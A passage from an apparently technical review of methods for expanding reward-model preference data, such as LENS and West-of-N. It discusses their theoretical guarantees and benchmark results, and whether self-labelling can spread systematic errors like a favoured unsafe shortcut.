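*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) presents LENS, a method that works with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a language model uses to represent each answer. LENS doesn't generate the text of any answers. It has four steps.

1. Train a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each embedding into 16 numbers and reconstructs the original from them. An extra term in the loss pushes preferred and rejected answers apart in the compressed space.
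2. Add small random noise to the compressed versions of judged answers, keep the most plausible results, and turn them back into embeddings.
3. Pair embeddings derived from preferred answers with embeddings derived from rejected ones, and assume that the preferred side still wins.
4. Train a small reward network on the original and new pairs.

No person could judge these pairs, because the new points have no text. The method relies entirely on the assumption that small changes in an embedding do not change which answer is better.

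The first theorem says when that assumption holds. Let $e^+$ and $e^-$ be the embeddings of a judged pair, $\hat e^+$ and $\hat e^-$ the new versions, and $r^*$ the best reward function that the network could learn for the original distribution. With high probability,

$$r^*(\hat e^+)-r^*(\hat e^-)\ge r^*(e^+)-r^*(e^-)-O(\sigma\sqrt d)-O(\varepsilon_{\text{rec}}).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise, $d$ is the number of compressed dimensions and $\varepsilon_{\text{rec}}$ bounds the reconstruction error. The new pair keeps its order if the original reward gap is larger than the two error terms. With 16 dimensions, $\sigma\sqrt d$ is 0.4 for a noise variance of 0.01 and 4 for a variance of 1. The guarantee therefore covers points close to judged answers that were easy to rank. It also defines correctness by $r^*$, the best fit to the original data, which may not match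 people's preferences away from that data.

The second theorem gives three conditions under which adding synthetic pairs reduces the reward model's estimation error: the reconstruction error shrinks like $N^{-p}$ as the number $N$ of original pairs grows, $N$ exceeds a threshold, and there are enough synthetic pairs. The informal statement allows any positive $p$, but the benefit is easiest to see when $p$ is above one half, because reconstruction error then shrinks faster than ordinary sampling error. This theorem also concerns error on the original distribution, so it does not guarantee lower error under distribution shift.

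The experiments began with 1,000 judged pairs and expanded them eightfold. Each trained reward model then picked the best of 16 answers, and a separate reward model scored that pick. LENS raised this score from 1.43 to 2.20 on conversations and from 0.78 to 1.48 on summaries. The strongest method that generated text raised it from 1.49 to 1.93 on conversations and from 0.69 to 1.23 on summaries. LENS also generated the extra data 18 times faster.

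A moderate amount of noise worked best. In a smaller expansion on the conversation data, the score was 1.63 with a noise variance of 0.001, 1.96 with 0.01 and 1.51 with 1. More noise produces points further from the original data, but it also makes the labels they inherit less reliable.

### Tests with shifted prompts or responses

Most of these experiments do not test on new kinds of prompts or tasks. Wang and colleagues train and test within the same robot tasks, and the three language studies test on held-out prompts or comparisons from the datasets used for training.

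The language studies do include a milder shift in the responses. People judged answers that often came from other models, but best-of-$n$ tests use the reward model to choose among the current policy's answers. Pace and colleagues found that their policy was orders of magnitude less likely to produce the human-judged answers than its own samples. The higher win rate with West-of-N is therefore evidence of improvement on responses outside the distribution of the human comparisons.

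Accuracy on human comparisons can miss this benefit. When Pace and colleagues repeated the method with newer policies, the reward model became less accurate on the original comparisons but better at picking out the policy's best answers.

But other models judged the chosen answers in all three language studies. If the evaluator and the reward model both favour long answers, for example, a reward model that learns to favour length more strongly will appear to have improved. West-of-N's main evaluator learned from held-out human comparisons in the same dataset, so it could easily have learned the same shortcuts. Pace and colleagues also used GPT-4 as an evaluator, which reduces this risk, although GPT-4 has its own biases.

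### Can self-labelling spread an error?

The circularity objection is that a reward model cannot correct its errors by training on its own answers. Such training may instead extend an error into a region where the model had no data, and the resulting labels are then used as evidence. In the driving example, confident pseudo-labels have this effect on the off-road weight.

Several results support the objection. Random self-labelled pairs lowered accuracy in the West-of-N experiments. Wang and colleagues tested an earlier robot method in which a language model rewrites an ambiguous trajectory and always labels its own version as better. The method performed poorly early in training on tasks with many dimensions. They attribute this to the difficulty of writing good low-level movements with a language model. The automatic label was then often wrong.

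Tao and colleagues compared several sources of labels on the same small datasets. The table shows the score of the best of 16 answers before and after an eightfold expansion.

| Source of the new labels | Conversations | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trained reward model | 1.49 to 1.93 | 0.69 to 1.23 |
| Language model judging its own answers | 1.49 to 1.77 | 0.69 to 0.95 |
| Reward model's own rankings | 1.49 to 1.63 | 0.69 to 0.75 |
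| Likelihood of each answer | 1.49 to 1.32 | 0.69 to 0.62 |
| Random embeddings from a simple distribution | 1.43 to 0.94 | 0.78 to 0.43 |

Labels from a separately trained reward model helped most, as one would expect if they contained information that the original 1,000 pairs lacked. Training the reward model on its own rankings still gave a small improvement, so circular labelling is not always harmful. Labels for poorly chosen points in the embedding space were the most harmful.

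The main reply to the objection is that a model can be unreliable on close pairs and still be right about extreme ones. West-of-N provides good evidence for this. When GPT-4 was used as the judge, the method's labels became more accurate as $N$ increased, eventually exceeding even the human labels given with high confidence. Pace and colleagues found no signs of overoptimisation up to $N=64$.

However, this reply works only for random errors, not systematic ones. Suppose 1% of sampled drives take the short cut, and the reward model wrongly scores it above the safe route. A random pair contains one drive of each kind, and is therefore mislabelled, about 2% of the time. With 64 samples, the chance that at least one takes the short cut is $1-0.99^{64}$, or 47%, and the model will then label it the best. Selection therefore makes this error more than twenty times as frequent, even though it nearly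 eliminates random labelling errors.

The tests with $N=64$ suggest that such errors were too rare to outweigh the benefit on those datasets. They do not show what would happen in a region where the human comparisons lack a feature that matters. A direct test would start with data that contain a known shortcut, such as cubes whose colour always matches their size. It would then add self-labelled pairs and reverse the correlation in the test data.

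Training on easy pairs can also hurt performance when the labels are correct. Metcalf and colleagues trained reward models on the 100 first-round pairs that people agreed on most. The resulting policies scored 0.55 at standing and 0.56 at walking, compared with 0.66 and 0.87 for 100 random pairs, although they did slightly better at running (1.08 against 1.01). A reward model may learn little about finer distinctions from pairs on which everyone agrees. West-of-N can compensate by generating many more pairs, but its labels are still least reliable on the close comparisons it leaves out.

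A few human answers would greatly help to detect a systematic error. In the driving example, ten random pairs have an 18% chance of including the short cut. Ten best-and-worst pairs have a 99.8% chance, because the selection that spreads the error also picks out the short cut. A person who checked those ten pairs before they entered the preference buffer would probably see that the label "preferred" had been given to a car crossing a field.
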